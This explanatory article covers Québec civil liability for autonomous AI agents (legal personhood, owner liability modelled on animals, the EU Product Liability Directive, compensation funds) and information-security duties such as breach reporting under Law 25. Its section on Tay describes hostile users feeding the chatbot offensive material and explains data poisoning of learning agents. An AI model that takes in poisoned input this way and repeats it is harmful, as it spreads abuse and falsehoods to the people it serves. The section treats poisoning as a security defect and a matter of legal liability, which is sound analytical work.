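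Property damage follows different rules. When two identified vehicles collide, each owner normally claims from their own insurer, and the insurers then divide liability using a chart of common collisions designed for human drivers. An insurer that has paid may try to recover the money from the car's manufacturer or the software developer. Articles 1465 and 1468 therefore matter mostly to insurers and to people with losses outside this arrangement.

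No autonomous vehicle is on sale or in operation in Québec, according to the public insurer, so the courts may not get a suitable case soon. In an authorised pilot project, however, the transport minister can require the manufacturer or distributor to reimburse the public insurer for bodily injuries. Fasken calls this the province's only explicit legislative response to the shift in risk from drivers to manufacturers. Autonomous shuttles in Candiac and Montréal operated under one such project, adopted in August 2018.

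### Making the agent a legal person

Personhood would allow a victim to sue the agent itself. Vermeys acknowledged that legal systems had already given legal personality to idols, temples and ships. Corporate personhood had once seemed just as strange. A draft European Parliament resolution had proposed "electronic persons" that would be responsible for the harm they caused.

The obvious objection is that an agent, unlike a corporation, has no money to pay damages. Le Club des juristes (2024), a French legal think tank, raised it too. Vermeys thought that insurance or a compensation fund, like the international funds for oil spills from tankers, could solve this. The American lawyer Curtis Karnow proposed an insurance scheme in 1996 in which developers would submit their agents for certification and pay a premium based on the risk. More intelligent agents would cost more to insure, and websites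 would have an incentive to turn away uncertified agents.

Vermeys instead rejected personhood because intelligence differs from reason, a distinction he also drew with his American co-authors. In Québec, article 1457 imposes liability on a person who is "endowed with reason". He borrowed the distinction from the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who described reason as the ability to grasp the world through thought and intelligence as the ability to manipulate it. He also quoted the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who argued that a being must be able to reflect on its actions as its own before it can contest a charge or repent. Like the French jurist Nathalie Nevejans, he considered robot personhood useless and out of place in a discussion of civil liability.

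The distinction is harder to apply now than in 2018, when Vermeys could quote the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio comparing a computer's capacity to learn with a frog's. Lacroix, a law professor at Ottawa, describes the discernment that fault requires as the ability to realise the nature, scope and possible consequences of one's acts. An agent in 2026 can often describe all of these before it acts. Lacroix and Hildebrandt would reply that a fluent description is not consciousness. They may be right, but there is no agreed test for machine consciousness, and courts would struggle to apply a rule that depended on one.

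Corporations pose a more basic problem for the argument. A corporation has no mind of its own, yet the law holds it liable through the people who act for it. A legislature could create a similar legal fiction for agents. Article 1457 explains why an agent is not liable today, but not whether a legislature should change the rule.

The practical case against personhood is stronger. If an insurer or a fund will pay, there is no need to make the agent a legal person. Its owner can insure it like a car, as Lacroix pointed out. She also warned that personhood could shield manufacturers and custodians from liability. A company could put a risky agent in a legal shell with little money and leave the victims to sue the shell. Vermeys's conclusion is therefore sound, but the insurance he mentioned in passing supports it better than Fromm does.

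Lacroix also tested a way around the requirement of reason. Article 49 of Québec's Charter of human rights and freedoms gives a remedy for unlawful interference with a right, and she argued that such interference can exist without fault. A robot might interfere with somebody's rights in this sense, but the Charter applies only between persons, so she returned to the question of the robot's status.

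### The owner of the algorithm

Vermeys found a useful model in the Civil Code's rule on animals. Under article 1466, an animal's owner must compensate for the harm it causes, even if it was in somebody else's custody or had escaped. Anyone using the animal at the time is liable along with the owner. This liability is strict, meaning that it does not depend on proof of fault and that careful behaviour is no defence. Vermeys proposed reading the article with "algorithm" in place of "animal".

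The buyer of an Echo speaker owns the device, but Amazon still owns Alexa, the AI inside it. If Alexa harmed a third party, Amazon would have to pay. Vermeys liked this result because it places liability on the party best able to limit the risk. He thought article 1465 would probably lead to a similar result, but ownership is a clearer test than custody. A person who misused the Echo might also be partly liable.

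Article 1466 would go further than Vermeys suggested, because it covers anyone who makes use of the animal, whether or not they misuse it. If "algorithm" replaced "animal", an ordinary Echo owner could be strictly liable, along with Amazon, for harm Alexa caused while answering a harmless question. To get the result Vermeys described, a legislature would have to limit the article's second paragraph to misuse or to people who use the agent in a business.

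The American paper he co-wrote the same year with Giuffrida and others supported a milder rule. It relied on the common law, which imposes strict liability for wild animals but usually requires foreseeable harm for domestic ones. On that model, a device's manufacturer, programmer or owner would face liability, or at least a higher duty of care, only if the device was clearly dangerous.

Alexa is also an unusually easy case because one company owns the algorithm and runs the service. A business in 2026 may build its agent from one company's model, another's software and its own data, so each owns part of what caused the harm. Ownership is even less useful for deciding who is liable when the code is open source, since its author may not know who is using it. Vermeys adopted Nevejans's answer that the person who developed the harmful application should in principle be liable. This is sensible,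 because that person chose what the agent would do and could test it first, but it bases liability on control instead of ownership, and control was also the main difficulty with custody under article 1465.

He then turned to the law of slavery, an institution he called repugnant. In *Wright v. Weatherly*, a Tennessee decision of 1835, the court explained that in some American states a master was liable for every trespass by a slave, even one committed outside the master's service and without his knowledge. Vermeys found the rule logical as a means of compensation, because slaves had no money to pay their victims, and autonomous agents have none either. This comparison led him to strict liability, as the rule on animals had.

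The comparison with slavery adds little, because liability should fall on somebody who can pay whether or not the comparison holds. It also fits badly with his own argument. Enslaved people had reason, and they lacked assets because the law denied them property, whereas an agent, on his account, lacks reason. Nor did slave law consistently make owners strictly liable. According to a source he cited, owners in some states did not have to pay for slaves' intentional wrongs.

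Vermeys did not ask Québec to adopt either model. He warned against hasty statutes and wanted legislators first to understand how a new regime would affect the use of agents and later innovation. He ended by citing the Federal Court of Appeal's reminder that metaphors about computers are only metaphors.

### The European Union's choice

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Québec's code is less explicit. Fadaei Kermani (2025), in *Qui doit payer le prix de l'IA ?*, a student research poster from the Université de Sherbrooke, lists the classification of generative AI among the gaps in article 1468.

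The directive also addresses the problem of proof that worried Vermeys. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely, and the company may rebut the presumption. Vermeys's rule on algorithms would relieve the victim of proving fault, but the victim would still have to prove what caused the harm, without the help of such disclosure or presumptions.

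European manufacturers can still avoid liability if scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The period for judging what could have been discovered can extend beyond the sale for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for example through updates. This suits software that changes every month better than a test fixed at the date of supply. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for it. This is close to the answer Vermeys took from Nevejans.

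The directive would do little for people defamed by a chatbot, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data but not harm to reputation. European legislators for a time considered a special civil liability regime for AI, according to a book extract from Éditions ENI. A separate AI liability proposal of 2022 would have made it easier for people bringing claims based on fault to obtain evidence and to link a defendant's fault to an AI system's output. The European Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025, leaving those claims largely to national law. Vermeys's reading of article 1465 would cover more of these harms than the directive does, provided a court could identify the custodian.

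### A fund, or clearer rules

Lacroix has given the fullest scholarly reply to Vermeys in Québec. She agreed with him about reason, personhood and the difficulty of dividing fault, but rejected his comparisons with animals and slaves because a robot is not a sentient being with biological needs. This objection misses his point, because he acknowledged the difference and borrowed only the liability rule, which applied to animal owners long before the Civil Code described animals as sentient.

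Lacroix's alternative is compulsory insurance backed by a state compensation fund. Owners or users would register and insure their robots, and victims would receive compensation without having to find out who was at fault. Lacroix conceded that this would add paperwork and make robots more expensive. The scheme would protect victims better than Vermeys's rule if the algorithm's owner had disappeared or had no money. However, manufacturers would have less reason to prevent harm if everybody's premiums paid for it. Karnow's risk-based premiums would reduce that problem, as would letting the fund recover its costs from the maker of a defective agent.

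Other jurists think Québec needs less change than this. In *Responsabilité civile, soft law et intelligence artificielle*, Guay (2026) argues that the existing regimes can handle AI if courts use soft law (standards and guidelines that are not binding in themselves) to define those regimes' conditions more precisely. This could work well for article 1465, because users would know from a recognised standard on supervising agents what they must do to prove the absence of fault. It would help less when a victim cannot find out why the agent acted as it did.

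The programme of the Association québécoise Henri Capitant's *Journée bilatérale Lyon-Québec* (2025) included a session at the Québec Court of Appeal on AI and civil liability, with Lacroix among the speakers. Vermeys does not appear to have published a revision of his 2018 position.

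## Information security and AI legislation in Québec and Canada

Organisations have a legal duty to protect the information they hold, but the law does not specify which technology they must use. In Québec, as in most Western jurisdictions, statutes require "reasonable", "adequate" or "sufficient" measures, and a company can't easily predict whether a court will find its measures good enough. Vermeys took up this problem in his 2010 book, *Responsabilité civile et sécurité informationnelle*. According to a summary from the publisher, Thomson Reuters, the book redefines the duty of information security as a duty to reduce the risks to information.

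The duty covers confidentiality (only authorised people see the information), integrity (it stays accurate and complete) and availability (authorised people can get it when they need it). These aims conflict. Gautrais, Trudel and Vermeys (2023), in *LCCJTI+*, a report for Québec's justice ministry, quoted a joke that the most secure computer is switched off, wiped and buried in concrete. Since no usable system is perfectly safe, an organisation has to assess what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and choose protections accordingly.

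The report credits this thesis to Vermeys's book and finds the same approach in the trade agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico, which favours risk-based cybersecurity over prescriptive rules. The similarity suggests a shared view but does not prove that either influenced the other.

### How a court would judge the measures

Vermeys (2004) had set out the legal test in an earlier article on computer viruses, *Computer "Insecurity" and Viral Attacks*. The usual requirements of fault, damage and a causal link apply. Vermeys wrote that no law forbade security flaws as such, so the court would ask what a reasonable, prudent and diligent system administrator would have done.

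Common industry practice is useful evidence but not conclusive, because a whole industry may be careless. Vermeys cited the Supreme Court of Canada for the point that following industry norms does not guarantee a defence, since the industry writes them for itself. He also reported a suggestion that a company should use any technology that costs less than the estimated damage multiplied by the risk. His later chapter on an economic model for the duty appears in the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Publications Nicolas Vermeys*.

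He expected a court to ask whether a suitable technology was generally available, whether the defendant could reasonably afford it, whether the industry already used it to some extent, and whether safety required it. A fifth question, whether its absence directly caused the injury, concerns causation more than fault.

The SQL Slammer worm is one of the easy cases. It briefly shut down networks on three continents by exploiting a flaw for which Microsoft had already offered a free patch. An administrator who ignored the patch would have trouble arguing that protection was too expensive.

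### The TJX breach, step by step

The attack on the retailer TJX is a harder case. Intruders were in its network from July 2005, but the company didn't discover them until December 2006. The breach affected about 45 million card users in Canada, the United States, Puerto Rico, the United Kingdom and Ireland. Suppose a Québec customer later found fraudulent charges on a card and sued.

The customer would first have to prove fault. Suppose that a better system would have cost $2 million, and that without it there was a 10% chance of a breach causing $50 million in losses. The probable damage is $5 million, so the company should have bought the system. But if a court counted only the company's own losses, and these were $10 million of the $50 million, the probable damage would be $1 million and the system would seem too expensive. Vermeys's formula does not specify whose losses count. Customers'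 losses should count, because the duty exists to protect other people.

The customer must then show damage, such as charges the bank refuses to refund. TJX could not rely on its terms of sale to escape liability for moral harm such as distress, because the Civil Code allows a contract to limit liability, but not for moral or bodily harm.

Causation is the hardest step. Vermeys (2023) pointed out in *Réflexion sur l'effectivité de l'obligation de divulgation d'incidents de sécurité* that dozens or even hundreds of companies may hold the same person's details, and that several may suffer breaches in the same period. Article 1480 can make each of two retailers liable for the whole loss if both were at fault and either could have been the source. The customer must still identify both retailers and prove that each was at fault, which is difficult for somebody who knows only that a thief had the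 card number.

### Telling people about a breach

Since September 2022, Law 25, Québec's reform of personal-information law, has required a company to notify the people affected and the Commission d'accès à l'information, the province's privacy regulator, of any confidentiality incident that creates a risk of serious harm. Victims must know about a breach before they can sue over it, and knowing also lets them cancel a card or change a password. If they do nothing, they cannot recover losses they could have avoided.

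Vermeys doubted that companies were complying, since only about thirty had reported incidents in the first two months. Using a survey in which 80.7% of Canadian companies said they had suffered a cyberattack in 2020, he estimated that only one company in 3,890 had met its duty to report. He called the figure very approximate, but it is too weak to use because he counted every attack as a reportable incident and the survey's publisher described its national results as anecdotal.

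His argument about incentives is better. Reporting an incident is expensive and damages a company's reputation, while the regulator is unlikely to find out if the company keeps quiet. He cited IBM figures showing that companies took an average of 277 days to detect and contain an attack, by which time they may see no point in reporting it. The regulator had also received only a quarter of the extra money it said it needed for the coming year. He thought the lack of penalties discouraged compliance too. Fines of up to $25 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, took effect in September 2023, but they do little if companies expect never to be caught.

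Too many notices can also make people stop reading them. Vermeys favoured Alberta's approach, in which the company tells only the regulator, which then decides whether customers need to know. This would prevent some useless warnings. One Québec pharmacy reported a serious risk because a delivery driver might have read customers' details on a wet, disintegrating box of medicines. But Alberta's approach would add a step before victims could protect themselves, and in Québec it would give more work to a regulator that Vermeys considered underfunded.

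He also objected that the duty covers only confidentiality and personal information. For example, a company need not report the theft of trade secrets. On his reading, it also need not report a bug that corrupts a file, but this is debatable because, by his own account, the statute's definition also includes loss of personal information and any other harm to it.

### Tay and data poisoning

Integrity matters more when a system learns from the information it receives. In 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter and learned from their messages. Hostile users sent it large amounts of offensive and false material, and within a day it was posting racist messages.

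Vermeys stressed that Tay's algorithm had worked perfectly. Nobody had broken into Microsoft's system or changed its code. He nevertheless blamed a security defect for any harm to the people Tay insulted, because its programmers had let strangers influence its behaviour so directly. On this view, Tay had a safety defect under article 1468, though he acknowledged that others might disagree.

An attacker can corrupt an intelligent agent by rewriting its code or by adding false data to the material it learns from, which is called data poisoning. A poisoned agent still finds patterns in that material as designed, but it makes bad decisions as a result. Data poisoning is harder to notice than a break-in because the program still runs normally.

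Tay also shows a weakness in Québec's legal definition of integrity. Under the 2001 Act to establish a legal framework for information technology, a document has integrity if one can verify that its information is complete and unaltered. The hostile tweets met that test because Tay received them exactly as users wrote them. The international standard that Vermeys uses elsewhere defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, which fits poisoning better.

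His conclusion is sound if "security" means controlling foreseeable risks. Anyone could write to Tay, so abuse was easy to predict, and Microsoft could have filtered the messages or reviewed them before the chatbot learned from them. But not every offensive answer is a security defect, because a chatbot may give one without being attacked. The victim would then have to rely on some other flaw in its design.

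### Court records

Courts cannot close all their files to the public, because justice is supposed to be public. Vermeys wrote a chapter on the right to privacy for *eAccess to Justice*, a collection on the move to digital courts. In *Introduction*, Benyekhlef pairs it with Graham Reynolds's chapter on the right to information about court proceedings, and treats both rights as values that new court technology must respect.

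The two rights conflict most visibly over names. Gautrais and colleagues noted that Canadian legal databases usually leave the parties' names in judgments, whereas publishers in Europe redact them. Redaction matters more when records are online, because a neighbour or employer who once had to visit the courthouse to read a file can now find a judgment by typing a name.

For courts too, information security includes availability, so protecting a record means being able to open it as well as keeping it confidential. Vermeys's profile on the website of ACT, the Cyberjustice Laboratory's research programme, lists a 2020 study on the standards and formats of documents in court files, and his own website lists a talk in April 2020 on court cybersecurity during the pandemic.

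### Two statutes that aged badly

Vermeys based his 2018 warning against hasty AI statutes partly on two American laws. The first was a District of Columbia rule on self-driving cars. As he read it, the person in the "control seat", ready to take over at any moment, was responsible for an accident. The rule did not provide for driverless taxis or cars without a steering wheel, and taken literally it would have banned them from the District.

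The second was Utah's Digital Signatures Act of 1995. The state repealed it in 2006, partly because it required public-key infrastructure, a badly chosen technology in which trusted bodies issue certificates linking a person to a cryptographic key. Québec's 2001 Act also included provisions for this kind of technology but did not make it compulsory. More than twenty years later, Gautrais and colleagues found no case law on those provisions.

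A passage Vermeys quoted from a chapter by F. Patrick Hubbard offers a serious reply to this warning. According to the passage, existing law may not be equipped for injuries caused by a machine that no "principal" directs. People injured while legislators wait could be left without compensation. Vermeys's own analysis supports this concern, since he expected the user of an autonomous agent to escape liability fairly easily and its maker to have a defence if nobody could have known of the defect.

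But legislators can help victims without repeating Utah's mistake of prescribing a particular tool or the District's mistake of assuming that a human would always be at the controls. They can specify who must pay and what the victim must prove, whatever the technology, as the European Union did when it extended its product liability rules to software. Vermeys's examples are a stronger argument against writing today's technology into law than against reforming liability now.

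### AIDA, Law 25 and the 2001 Act

Vermeys returned to legislation in the 2023 report he wrote with Vincent Gautrais and Pierre Trudel. The ministry had asked the three professors how to update the 2001 Act, and the report presents their joint opinions.

They commented briefly on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), the federal proposal in Bill C-27 that would have required businesses to identify and reduce the risks of their AI systems. They called it "nébuleux" (nebulous) because many provisions were imprecise and depended on future regulations. The government had also not yet tabled planned changes, so they found the bill's force hard to assess. AIDA lapsed in January 2025 without becoming law.

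The three authors wanted any law aimed at a single technology to have a clear justification and a precise definition of what it covers. AIDA did not meet the second requirement, because it left even the definition of the "high-impact" systems it targeted to regulations. Their criticism was fair, although leaving technical details to regulations is also a sensible way to avoid Utah's mistake, since a government can change a regulation faster than a statute.

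They thought Québec should consider going beyond Law 25 and the 2001 Act on automated decisions. Since September 2023, Law 25 has required an organisation to tell people when it makes a decision about them entirely by automated means and, on request, to explain the main factors behind it. The 2001 Act deals only with automated transactions. Under that Act, a business that sells through a preprogrammed system must give customers a way to report, prevent or correct mistakes, or risk having the transaction cancelled.

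The professors proposed adding data "processing" to the operations the 2001 Act regulates, so that the Act would cover AI systems that draw conclusions from data. This would avoid the need for a separate statute for each new technology. But they did not specify the resulting duties, so it is unclear what a person refused a loan by an algorithm would gain.

They also opposed separate security rules for AI, cloud computing and connected devices, arguing that highly specialised laws would miss some risks. A general duty can cover an attack like the one on Tay, but a small company would still need guidance on how to check its training data. Guay would let courts draw on non-binding standards. Gautrais and colleagues were more wary of these standards because they are numerous, often vague, expensive to obtain and shaped by the interests of particular players.

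They did accept specific rules for fields with their own problems, such as self-driving cars. This is compatible with Vermeys's criticism of the District of Columbia, as long as legislators understand the cars before they write the rules.

For general guidance they looked to the harmonisation committee created by the 2001 Act, which could publish model policies for small businesses and help choose and validate technical standards. They said the committee had done little in twenty years and asked the government to give it the means to do more, since a small business without lawyers or security staff can do little with an instruction to be "reasonable".
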